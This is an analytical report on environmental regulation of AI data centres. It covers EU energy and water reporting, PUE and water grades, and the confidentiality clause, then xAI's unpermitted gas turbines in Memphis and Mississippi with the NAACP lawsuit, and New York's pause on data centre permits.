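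An accord for moderators would also need conditions that inspectors could check, such as how many hours of violent video each person watches, how long the breaks are and whether a psychiatrist is available. Psychological harm itself is harder to see than a crack in a building's column and may appear months later. The software that measures moderators' performance probably already records much of the data on viewing hours and breaks.

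## Energy and water reporting by data centres in the EU

Data centre operators already keep detailed records of their electricity use because it is one of their biggest costs. Since 2024 the EU has required operators of larger sites to report their energy and water use to a central database, though the scheme requires nothing beyond disclosure. Only about a third of these operators reported in the first round, and the public cannot see the figures for any single site. That should change a little in August 2027, when each reporting site is due to get a public label with grades from A to G.

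### What operators report

The Energy Efficiency Directive, which the EU revised in 2023, requires member states to make data centres publish information about their energy performance. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details.

The regulation applies to data centres whose installed servers, storage and network equipment have a combined rated power of at least 500 kilowatts (kW), excluding cooling. Equipment that drew 500 kW all year would use about 4.4 gigawatt-hours. Operators cannot necessarily avoid the reporting duty by spreading a large site over several buildings, because a group of buildings can count as one data centre.

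The data centre's operator has to report. The travel company with the chatbot does not, and neither does the model's developer unless it runs its own data centre. Many sites are "colocation" data centres, where customers install and manage their own servers and the operator supplies space, power and cooling. The operator can measure the building's electricity use but may know little about the servers inside.

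Operators first had to report by 15 September 2024, and since then by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year. They give the site's owner, location, type, opening date, floor area and installed computing power. They also report the site's total energy use, the energy used by its computing equipment, its water intake, the amount of waste heat reused, and how much of the energy was renewable. In the first round, they could leave out several of these figures that they had not measured for technical reasons.

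The Commission can see every site's report, and each member state can see the reports from its own territory. Everybody else gets only totals and averages for each country and for the EU.

### Power usage effectiveness

The scheme's best-known measure is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. The difference between the two goes mainly on cooling and on losses in the power supply. If a site uses 120 GWh a year, of which 100 GWh is for computing, its PUE is:

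120 ÷ 100 = 1.2

A perfect score would be 1.0. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), a March 2026 draft of the label rules, puts the current European average at 1.6 and calculates that a site that cut its score from 1.6 to 1.2 would use 25% less electricity. This is correct if the energy used for computing stays the same.

PUE gives odd results when the servers' energy use changes. If the operator installs servers that do the same work with half the energy, the site's other energy use falls only from 20 to 15 GWh, because some of the cooling and power equipment has to run whatever the load. The site then uses 46% less electricity, but its PUE gets worse. If the operator instead fills the building with more servers, the PUE may improve while total use rises by 43%. The grades in the table use the bands in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act*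 (2026), which accompanied the March draft.

| Invented example | Computing | Everything else | Total | PUE | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 GWh | 20 GWh | 120 GWh | 1.20 | B |
| More efficient servers | 50 GWh | 15 GWh | 65 GWh | 1.30 | C |
| More servers | 150 GWh | 22 GWh | 172 GWh | 1.15 | A |

Idle servers count as computing equipment too, so an operator who switches them off to save electricity could end up with a lower grade.

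PUE gives operators no credit for making their computing equipment more efficient, even though that equipment uses 83% of the energy at a site with a PUE of 1.2. This is a serious weakness in a rule that is supposed to deal with AI. Uptime Intelligence, a research service for the data centre industry, expected most operators to find the label acceptable but complained in *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) that the draft did not address the efficiency of the computing equipment.

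Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres of water a site takes in for each kWh that its computing equipment uses. Improving PUE often worsens WUE. For example, evaporative cooling uses water to save electricity, so a site that installs it may get a better PUE and a worse WUE. WUE also does not account for whether the water comes from a wet or a dry region.

### The first round

The consultancy EY and two research institutes analysed the first reports for the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which does not represent the Commission's official position. By June 2025, nine months after the deadline, 770 data centres had reported, or 35% of the study's estimated EU total of 2,199.

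| Country | Estimated sites | Sites that reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| EU | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

The study had no usable data from six countries, including Czechia, Romania and Estonia. Estonia's data was unusable because the country had supplied ranges instead of exact figures. Germany has about a fifth of the estimated sites but provided 44% of the reports, so German sites are overrepresented in the EU averages.

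The 35% figure is rough. The estimate of 2,199 data centres relies partly on an online directory that they join voluntarily, so it may miss some sites. The 770 that reported include some below the EU threshold, because German law requires data centres to report from 300 kW. Both problems would make the reporting rate look higher than it was, although the directory could also list sites too small to have to report, which would have the opposite effect.

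The reports probably cover an even smaller share of the electricity that data centres use. The average site reported using 19.8 GWh, so 770 sites would have used about 15,000 GWh, or 15 terawatt-hours (TWh), in 2023. The Commission estimates that the EU's data centres used 68 TWh in 2024, according to CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*. The years differ, and the 68 TWh may include small sites, but those differences can't explain much of such a wide gap.

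### Averages that don't add up

| First-round figure | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Installed computing power | 17,075 kW | 1,287 kW |
| Total energy use | 19.8 GWh | 8.0 GWh |
| Energy used for computing | 15.5 GWh | 5.4 GWh |
| Water input | 21,214 m³ | 647 m³ |
| Renewable energy | 16.8 GWh | 5.3 GWh |

Some of these averages are hard to believe. Equipment with a rated power of 17,075 kW would use about 150 GWh if it ran at full power all year, but the average reported energy use for computing is a tenth of that. Data centres run below capacity, but the medians suggest that they use nearly half of what they would at full power. A few operators may have entered watts as kilowatts. The study attributes some of its other strange figures to outliers, and possibly to confusion over units. People interviewed for the study thought the average for backup generators was far from reality.

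The water figures are worse. Dividing the average water input by the average computing energy gives 1.37 litres per kWh, which would earn the lowest grade on the new label. Using medians instead gives 0.12, which would narrowly miss the highest grade. Neither is a proper estimate, because the water and energy figures come from different sets of sites. Averages and medians are both reasonable summaries of the database, but here they put the typical site near opposite ends of the scale, so little should be based on either result.

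In Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*, Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, one of the two research institutes, described other faults in the reporting. Some operators had reported more energy for their computing equipment than for the whole site, which is impossible. Colocation operators often lacked data on their customers' machines. Operators also had to report how much water went into a site, which overstates consumption where the site returns some of it.

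*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that the Commission considers only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable. With a reporting rate of 35%, this means the Commission has reliable figures for roughly 28% of the data the law was meant to collect.

### The second round

In 2025 operators reported on their energy use in 2024. Hinterholzer expected later rounds to bring more reports and better data, which would be normal for a new scheme. But Uptime Intelligence's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) found that worries about confidentiality had compromised the second round and that problems with data quality remained.

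The Netherlands was the first country to publish its figures and published them more openly than any other, which is partly why Uptime Intelligence could see the persistent errors. One of the better arguments for publishing more data is that outsiders can point out mistakes in it.

### Why the figures cannot isolate AI

Even the Commission, which has full access to the database, cannot work out from it how much electricity Europe uses to answer chatbot questions, because operators report one energy figure for all the computing in a data centre. The same data centre may store a bank's records, run a video service, train one AI model and use another to answer questions.

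Suppose a site reports 100 GWh of computing energy and a PUE of 1.2, and one of its tenants runs a chatbot that answers 20 billion requests a year. If the chatbot accounts for a quarter of the computing energy, its share of the site's total energy is 30 GWh, or 1.5 watt-hours per request. If it accounts for a tenth, the figure is 0.6 watt-hours per request. The database contains the 100 GWh and the data needed to calculate the PUE, but not the chatbot's share or the number of requests, which are both needed to calculate the energy per request.

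The operator of a colocation site might not know them either. A cloud provider could probably at least separate inference from training, as Heim and colleagues argued, but the EU's regulation does not require it to. In the March draft, the Commission proposed dropping the existing indicators on data traffic, which some operators had found difficult to report. Traffic is a poor measure of AI work, since a short answer can take a lot of computing, but dropping it would leave even less to compare energy use with.

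A question typed in Paris may go to a data centre in Virginia, and the EU's database would then not include the energy used to answer it. European data centres also handle requests from outside Europe, so a rise in Europe's total would not necessarily mean that Europeans were using more AI.

### The secrecy clause

The directive requires data centres to publish their information, except where the law protects trade secrets or confidentiality. Article 5 of the 2024 regulation made that exception the general rule by requiring the Commission and member states to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres". The article also classes this information as commercially sensitive under the EU's freedom-of-information rules, so a journalist or resident who asks for a site's water use can expect a refusal.

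Schmidt and Joyner traced the clause to the industry. In its December 2023 draft, the Commission said only that the data would be published in aggregated form. In early 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed the same new article, which appeared almost word for word in the final text that March. A year later, a senior Commission official reminded national authorities by email that they had to keep data on individual sites secret.

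DigitalEurope had worried about "access requests from competitors and NGOs", as quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*. The concern about competitors is reasonable, since a colocation company's energy figures could show a rival how much spare capacity the company has and what it pays to run the building. The clause also covers water use, though it is harder to see how a competitor would profit from knowing how many litres a site used.

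Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules, in particular the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention, could not recall a comparable case in two decades. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam argued that authorities should decide what deserves protection case by case. That seems the right approach, though it would mean more work for officials.

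The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. An EU official added that the Commission had received many comments on the subject and adopted a text that reflected them. Microsoft said it supported greater transparency and was taking steps towards it "while protecting confidential business information".

According to people close to the matter, the Commission also fears that operators would stop reporting if their figures became public. Uptime Intelligence's account of the second round gives this fear some support. But reporting is a legal duty, and about two-thirds of the sites failed to report in the first round even though the clause already protected them. If a government expects companies to ignore a duty they dislike, it has an enforcement problem, and secrecy has serious drawbacks as a way to deal with it.

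In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament called the clause "unlawful" and asked the Commission to delete it (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). The Commission was then revising the regulation to introduce the label. According to the law firm Philip Lee, the March draft kept the clause except for the information shown on the label.

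### The label

The European Commission planned to present the label in early June but postponed it amid a dispute over nuclear power, according to *EU delays data center sustainability label after heavy criticism* (Giordano and Pollet, 2026). It adopted and published the rules on 21 September as the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (European Commission, 2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had two months to examine them.

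The database will produce the first labels by 15 August 2027, using what operators have reported. Each label will give one grade for PUE and another for WUE:

| | A | G |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.15 or lower | Above 1.9 |
| WUE | 0.1 litres per kWh or lower | Above 1.0 litres per kWh |

It will also show the site's location and size category, whether the site can adjust its electricity use to help the grid, and whether it is ready to supply waste heat to others. A site with the right pipes but no customer for its heat could still count as ready.

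The grades are based on ratios, such as litres of water per kWh, so they don't show people who live near a data centre how much water it takes from a river or aquifer. A site that uses 1,000 GWh a year for computing and gets an A for water, with 0.1 litres per kWh, would take in 100 million litres a year. A site that uses 5 GWh and gets a G, with 1.2 litres per kWh, would take in 6 million. The site with the better grade would use almost 17 times as much water, but its neighbours could not calculate this from the label because the energy figure remains secret.

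It is also unclear who will act on the grades. Chatbot users don't know which data centre will process their questions, so they can't use the grades as shoppers use the energy label on a fridge. Investors and large customers are more likely to use them. The law firm Linklaters expects the label to affect access to green finance and public bodies' purchasing decisions (*Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, 2026). A government department required to choose a cloud provider with good grades could influence an operator more than many concerned individuals could.

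### Improving on paper

Operators can raise some of their scores without changing anything at the site, most clearly the score for renewable energy. IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* took its headline figure from the first-round data, but most of that renewable share is based on guarantees of origin. These certificates show that a certain amount of renewable electricity was produced somewhere, and a data centre can buy them separately from the electricity it uses.

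The average site reported 12.5 GWh of renewable energy covered by certificates and 0.04 GWh from its own solar panels or other equipment. In the figures for Germany, certificates made up 98% of the renewable total. A site that runs on ordinary grid electricity could raise its reported renewable share from 0% to 100% by buying certificates, and the power stations that supply it would burn as much gas as before. Certificates can help pay for new wind and solar farms, but they can also come from old dams that would have run anyway.

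The July 2026 draft of the label rules would not have solved this. According to Linklaters, the basic indicator accepted certificates from any connected electricity market and did not require the renewable power to be produced when the data centre was using electricity, so solar power generated on a June afternoon could cover consumption on a December night. A second, stricter indicator counted only new power sources and took account of timing. The label was to show the two separately, so an informed buyer could tell them apart, although the basic indicator will produce the more favourable figure.

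Changes to measurement rules can also change a site's grade. The July draft required operators to measure computing energy at the server racks, closer to the machines than before. This would worsen PUE scores, although Linklaters expected it to improve them. If 2 of the 100 GWh in the earlier example are lost on the way to the racks, the computing figure falls to 98 GWh and the PUE rises from 1.20 to 1.22, even though the site uses the same amount of electricity. The draft also let operators subtract the energy they use to raise the temperature of waste heat for reuse, which would lower the PUE of sites that supply district heating. This correction is sensible because a site would otherwise get a worse grade for supplying that heat.

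Comparisons between the 2024 reports and the first labels will therefore need care. Member states are supposed to verify the reports, but Linklaters notes that the Commission will not consider certification or auditing of the data until its first review, due by the end of 2028.

### Operators' objections

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, criticised the label on the day the Commission adopted it. According to *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026), the association thinks it is unfair to rate data centres in Finland and southern Spain on the same scale. A data centre in a hot place needs more energy for cooling, however well its owner runs it.

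The Commission has partly addressed this by requiring each label to come with an explanation of the effects of climate, size and age, and it intends the scheme mainly for comparing sites in the same region. The association replies that the explanation does not change the grade, and many readers will look only at the grade. Still, adjusting the grade for climate would hide the fact that the same data centre would use more electricity in Seville than in Helsinki, which a company should know when deciding where to build.

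The association also objects that an operator can improve its water grade by choosing cooling that uses more electricity. This is true, which is why the label shows two separate grades. Whether saving water is worth the extra electricity depends on how dry the location is, which the accompanying explanation is also supposed to cover. Peters overstates the label's effect by describing it as "restricting" evaporative cooling, since an operator may still use such cooling and accept a lower water grade.

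Microsoft asked for a more generous water scale, with the best grade for anything below 0.3 litres per kWh and the worst, G, only above 2.0. The Commission kept its limits of 0.1 and 1.0, so a site that uses 1.5 litres per kWh will get a G, which it would have avoided on Microsoft's scale. Microsoft was more successful with the secrecy clause.

A better objection, which the industry has emphasised less, is that the Commission set the bands partly by analysing the first round of data, which included sites with impossible energy figures. If many sites get the same grade, or if poor data put the boundaries in odd places, the label will not help anybody choose between data centres. The Commission can change the scale when it reviews the scheme.

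Finally, the association warns that the label could push investment out of the EU, but it gives no estimate. The direct cost looks small because the database generates the labels from information that operators already have to report. An operator with a bad grade could lose customers or financing, but it would leave Europe for this reason only if it thought the grade mattered more than being close to its European customers.

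### Minimum standards

The Commission is also preparing rules that would set binding limits. ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), a notice from an EU energy efficiency service, reports that a public consultation runs until 14 December 2026 and that the Commission plans a proposal for the second quarter of 2027. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it, so the limits are still some way off.

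DIGITALEUROPE's *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) opposes setting standards for data centres for now. It argues that meaningful standards require several rounds of solid data, and that bad ones could distort the market. The poor quality of the first-round data makes this a strong argument, but the industry weakened it by reporting incompletely and campaigning to stop outsiders from checking the figures.

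The timetable also supports the group's argument. According to the European Commission's *Minimum performance standards for EU data centres*, the study meant to support the new standards began at the end of January 2026 and will take about 24 months. It should therefore finish in early 2028, more than half a year after the planned proposal. The study also builds on the first two reporting rounds, which had the worst problems.

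Other rules suggest that standards are feasible. According to the Commission's 2025 assessment, Germany's Energy Efficiency Act requires existing data centres to reach a PUE of 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030. New ones must also reuse 10% of their heat if they open from July 2026, rising to 20% if they open from July 2028. Operators with about 90% of Europe's data centre capacity have joined a voluntary agreement, the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact. Its PUE target is 1.3, or 1.4 in warmer places, so these operators have already accepted a numerical target and one way to adjust it for differences in climate, such as that between Finland and Spain.

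However, a legal limit on PUE could penalise operators that save energy. If the EU set the maximum at 1.25, the operator in the earlier example that halved its computing energy would break the law with a PUE of 1.30 and a total of 65 GWh, while the one that filled its building with more servers would comply with 172 GWh. Regulators could avoid this by adding a standard for the computing equipment. The Commission may consider indicators for that equipment when it reviews the label, but it would first need to decide how to measure useful work, and there is no agreed unit for the work a chatbot does.

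## Air pollution permits for xAI's gas turbines

The US Clean Air Act goes much further than the EU's reporting scheme for data centres, because it requires a company to get a permit before building a large source of air pollution. xAI still installed dozens of gas turbines without a permit, first in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 and then, from August 2025, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In October 2026 a federal judge rejected the exemption xAI had relied on in Southaven, but the case has not yet gone to trial.

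### Why xAI makes its own electricity

A large data centre can wait years for a grid connection. According to Gaffney in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, the local grid could not supply xAI's Colossus 2 data centre as soon as the company wanted, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. xAI, now part of Musk's SpaceX, uses Colossus 2 to train its chatbot, Grok. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation that is suing xAI, says the data centre also runs Grok.

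Waiting is expensive. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centres can earn $10–12 million a year per megawatt. At the lower figure, the 495 MW of turbines that xAI had in Southaven by the end of 2025 could support almost $5 billion of revenue a year, or more than $400 million a month.

Generating power on site avoids the wait for a grid connection, but it subjects the operator to air pollution law. Burning gas in a turbine produces nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog. A rule that only limits grid connections could therefore worsen local air pollution by pushing operators towards on-site turbines.

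### Permission before construction

Under the Clean Air Act, each state writes a plan for meeting national air quality limits. Once the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves the plan, it is enforceable under federal law. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) describes how this works in Mississippi.

A plant like xAI's counts as a major source if it could emit at least 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as NOx. Potential emissions are normally calculated as if the plant ran at full capacity all year, unless a binding limit prevents it from doing so. Before building a major source, the company must use computer modelling to show that the plant will not push pollution above the national limits. The public can comment, and the permit must require the best available pollution controls.

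Smaller plants also need a state permit unless they fall under one of 15 exemptions. One exemption covers "mobile sources", but none covers temporary equipment. Separate federal rules apply to plants that could emit at least ten tons a year of a single hazardous pollutant, such as formaldehyde.

If regulators do nothing, citizens can sue the polluter themselves. SB 947 gives Californian employees no similar right to sue. Citizens must give 60 days' notice for some claims, but not for a claim that a company built a major source of pollution without a permit. A court can order the plant to stop and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

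### Memphis

xAI's first data centre, Colossus 1, began operating in June 2024. The table follows the growth of its turbines and those in Southaven, using figures from the NAACP, Gaffney and Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*.

| Date | Location | Turbines without a permit | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Memphis | 16 | 105 MW |
| March 2025 | Memphis | 35 | 421 MW |
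| October 2025 | Southaven | 18 | Not comparable |
| December 2025 | Southaven | 27 | 495 MW |
| July 2026 | Southaven | 69 | About 1,775 MW |

xAI applied for a permit in Memphis about six months after it began running the turbines, according to *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025). Fortune reported that local officials said an exemption allowed the company to run the turbines without a permit for up to 364 days. Patrick Anderson, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, replied that there was no such exemption for turbines and that the 364 days had passed anyway. The centre, which represents the NAACP, notified xAI in June 2025 that it intended to sue.

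On 2 July the Shelby County Health Department issued a permit for 15 turbines. A satellite image from the day before showed at least 24 on the site, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). The permit, which expires in January 2027, limits NOx emissions to 87 tons a year. The turbines must use selective catalytic reduction, which mixes ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst that turns most of the NOx into nitrogen and water.

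The NAACP estimates that the first 16 turbines alone could have emitted hundreds of tons a year. The permit therefore imposed a real limit, but only after the data centre had run for about a year. In Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, Anderson says that the health department never stepped in over the unpermitted turbines.

### Across the state line

Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, but most of its electricity comes from turbines about a mile away in Mississippi, where Shelby County's health department has no authority. On 25 July 2025, 23 days after the Memphis permit, xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) about its plans and said it believed it could run the turbines without permits. MDEQ agreed four days later, saying the turbines were exempt as long as each one stayed on its trailer and left within 12 months. Three turbines were on the site by 1 August.

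The letter set no limit on the number of turbines. In May 2026, when there were 46, MDEQ told Mississippi Today that xAI did not have to notify it before adding more. In July, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) counted 59, based on the company's communications with regulators. Two weeks later, MDEQ counted 69.

Because the 12-month limit applied to each turbine separately, xAI could run an unpermitted power plant for much longer than a year by adding new turbines. On 30 July 2026, MDEQ ordered xAI to start retiring the turbines in August but relaxed the limit for 13 of them, letting three stay up to five months beyond it. The last of the 69 must stop by 14 July 2027. xAI had asked for more time because delivery of 41 permanent turbines was delayed.

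Those turbines have a permit. MDEQ sent the EPA a draft on 22 December 2025 and asked for any comments by 6 January, according to emails quoted by Our Tupelo (2026). One email said MDEQ's upper management wanted the draft ready for public notice by 15 January. A state board unanimously approved the permit in March, and the NAACP and two other groups appealed.

### Is a turbine on a trailer mobile?

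MDEQ's exemption is hard to reconcile with the federal rules. The EPA's standard for stationary turbines covers any turbine that does not propel itself while working, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability". The exemption for mobile sources is meant for machines such as cars, trains and construction equipment. In Southaven, xAI laid concrete pads under its turbines, connected them to gas lines and transformers, and fitted some with exhaust stacks about three storeys high.

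Officials in Memphis had relied on a similar exemption for "nonroad engines", which lets some portable engines run without a permit. In a January 2026 rule quoted by the NAACP, the EPA wrote that it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources. Nearly two weeks later, a thermal drone filmed unpermitted turbines running in Southaven, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, a legal group that represents the NAACP. When the NAACP sued xAI on 14 April, neither the EPA nor Mississippi had done so.

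Instead, the federal government tried to end the NAACP's case. The Department of Justice argued in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), filed on 15 June, that only the executive branch can decide whether to enforce federal law, so the government's right to join a citizen's lawsuit includes a right to dismiss it. The department also said that cutting off the turbines would threaten national security, because the AI they power supports military operations. Gaffney reports that a Pentagon official told the court Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models capable of supporting national security work. This gives the Pentagon a reason to keep Grok running, but it does not explain why Grok needs turbines without the usual pollution controls.

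Judge Debra Brown let the government join the NAACP's pollution case against xAI on 19 October but ruled that the government could not end the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The Justice Department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it can end the case (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

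On 30 October Brown refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan. She also held that citizen lawsuits under the Clean Air Act are constitutional, because the plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brown accepted that MDEQ had told xAI its position but did not consider the court bound by that position.

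The ruling removes xAI's main defence but does not decide whether the company broke the law or what it must pay. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), xAI has also asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, saying that the military relies on Grok for targeting.

By early May the NAACP had asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines before a final judgment, much as interim orders stop conduct in competition cases before a final decision. Earthjustice's list of developments, last updated on 30 October, includes no decision on the NAACP's request.

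### How much pollution?

The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines in place by December 2025 could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year, nearly seven times the threshold for a major source, and 19 tons of formaldehyde, almost twice the threshold for that pollutant. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation of more than 5,000 tons of NOx, presumably because there were more turbines by then.

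These are estimates of what the turbines could emit, and actual emissions may be much lower. A thermal image from October 2025 showed that at least nine of the 18 turbines then on site were running, so some may have been idle. But the law uses potential emissions because a regulator has to decide on a permit before there are any emissions to measure.

The permit for the permanent plant shows how much difference pollution controls can make. It allows 1,200 MW of turbines to emit 423 tons of NOx a year, or 0.35 tons per megawatt. The NAACP's estimate for the 27 temporary turbines works out at about ten times that rate, or 3.4 tons per megawatt. Fourteen of the 27 had catalytic controls. The other 13, mostly larger machines, relied on water injection, which lowers the flame temperature. The NAACP says the best controls could cut NOx from those 13 by 90% or more.

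Measurements of the air itself are less conclusive. In June 2025 a contractor for the City of Memphis took samples at three places on two days, and the city reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants tested. But the contractor did not measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog, and two days are too few to show what people breathe over a year.

Researchers at the University of Tennessee found from satellite data that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide, one of the nitrogen oxides, had risen by 79% immediately around Colossus 1 since xAI arrived. Satellites measure the gas in the whole column of air above a place, so the increase at ground level may be different, and average levels may have risen much less than the peaks.

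Ozone readings in Memphis and in DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, have exceeded the federal limit in recent years. The turbines could make this problem worse, but they cannot be its only cause, because the number of bad ozone days in DeSoto County has been rising since 2019.

MDEQ's air division chief said that "not a single person around our facilities" would breathe unhealthy levels of pollution, as quoted in TechRepublic's *Elon Musk’s AI Power Plant Approved in Mississippi, Sparking Community Backlash*. He was defending the permit for the permanent plant, so his assurance is little evidence about the turbines that had no permit. A permit would have required modelling for those turbines too, and the federal standard for hazardous pollutants would have required emissions tests, so the evidence is weak partly because xAI skipped these steps.

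### The company's case

xAI's best argument is that it asked the state regulator before bringing in the turbines and got written approval. It would be harsh to impose the maximum penalty on a company that followed its regulator's advice, and the Clean Air Act tells courts to consider good faith when they set penalties. But xAI also knew that the advice was open to challenge, because the NAACP's lawyers had threatened to sue over the Memphis turbines five weeks before it wrote to MDEQ.

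The company also says it is quickly replacing the temporary turbines with the permitted plant, adding new pollution controls in the meantime, and spending millions of dollars on sound walls and silencers. Gaffney found that a $7 million wall did little to reduce the noise in nearby homes.

Supporters point to the economic benefits. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, announced in January 2026 that xAI would invest more than $20 billion in Southaven and create hundreds of permanent jobs. The investment is large for the area, but even 1,000 jobs would mean $20 million of investment per job. Most of these benefits come from the data centres, which xAI could also have powered with permitted turbines if it had been willing to start later.

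### Months to build and months to challenge

| Event in Southaven | Time since the first turbines arrived |
|---|---|
| 27 turbines on site | 4½ months |
| State approves the permanent plant | 7 months |
| NAACP sues | 8½ months |
| State sets dates for retiring the turbines | 12 months |
| Judge rules that the turbines are not mobile sources | 15 months |
| Last of the 69 turbines must stop | 23½ months |

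The permits did not take especially long. Mississippi went from draft permit to approval in less than three months, and Memphis went from application to permit in about six. But xAI could install turbines within days, much faster than lawyers could stop them. If the court takes another nine months to reach a final judgment, all 69 turbines should already have shut down under the state's schedule. It would then be too late to order them switched off, leaving only penalties and other remedies.

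The penalties are small compared with the revenue. One violation would cost at most about $45 million a year, or roughly 1% of the $5 billion in revenue that 495 MW could support. The NAACP makes three claims, and the maximum penalty for three violations would be less than 3% of that revenue. A court could count more violations, but a company in a hurry might reasonably treat the likely fine as part of what it pays for electricity.

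Tougher treatment of repeat offenders seems to reduce pollution. In *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), the economists Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer modelled how industrial plants respond to enforcement of the Clean Air Act. They estimated that the damage from air pollution would rise by 164% if regulators stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly but collected the same total in fines. The figure comes from a simulation of ordinary factories and power stations, for which a month's delay costs far less than it does for an AI company. In Southaven, MDEQ gave xAI an exemption in four days, even though the company had already run up to 35 turbines without a permit in Memphis.

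## Limits on new data centres in New York and Ireland

xAI had turbines running in Southaven months before Mississippi approved a permanent power plant. A government can avoid that kind of race by refusing new data centres before anyone starts building, which New York began to do in July 2026. Ireland did much the same around Dublin from 2021 to 2025, so there is already some evidence on how such limits work. A utility in Ohio ended a similar freeze by making data centres pay for the power they reserve.

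### New York's pause

Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026. It stops New York's Department of Environmental Conservation from processing discretionary permits to build or expand data centres that use, or could use, 50 MW or more. The affected permits may include air, water, wetlands and stormwater permits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). No other state had imposed a similar statewide pause.

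The pause lasts until another agency, the Department of Public Service, finishes a study of data centres' environmental effects. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline.

New York's order does not affect applications that DEC had accepted as complete before 14 July, or permits from local governments, so a developer that already had its state permits can still build during the pause. Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) overstated the pause by reporting that nobody could build a large data centre in the state while it lasted.

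According to ISOC LIVE's *New York State E.O. 62*, the study must cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. The required topics do not include what the computers are used for. Hochul also asked the Department of Public Service to consider a fund through which data centres would pay in advance for grid improvements. Another agency had 60 days to publish guidance for towns on what to ask of developers, such as local hiring or money for child care.

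The order counts buildings on the same or adjoining land together, so an operator cannot avoid the 50 MW threshold by splitting a data centre into several buildings there. An operator could still stay under the threshold by building two 45 MW data centres in different towns.

The order exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, including those of Empire AI, a research consortium. An AI company might argue that the research exemption covers a data centre used to train experimental models, which would be harder to argue for one used to answer customers' questions. This could be a problem, because people worried about dangerous capabilities would probably rather exempt the data centre that serves customers.

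### The legislature's bill

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, S10642, in June. Hochul had not signed it by 2 December, when *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported that it was on its way to her desk. The table compares the order with the New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026).

| | Executive order (in force) | S10642 (unsigned) |
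|---|---|---|
| Pause applies from | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| Length of pause | Until the study is finished | One year |
| Deadline for the study | None | 18 months |
| Projects that can continue | Those with complete applications, and exempt uses | Those already under construction |
| Existing sites | No new duties unless they expand | Efficiency, renewable energy and separate rates |

The bill's pause would end after a year, but the state would have 18 months to finish the study, so DEC could spend six months approving data centres without the findings. The order avoids this problem by tying the end of the pause to the study.

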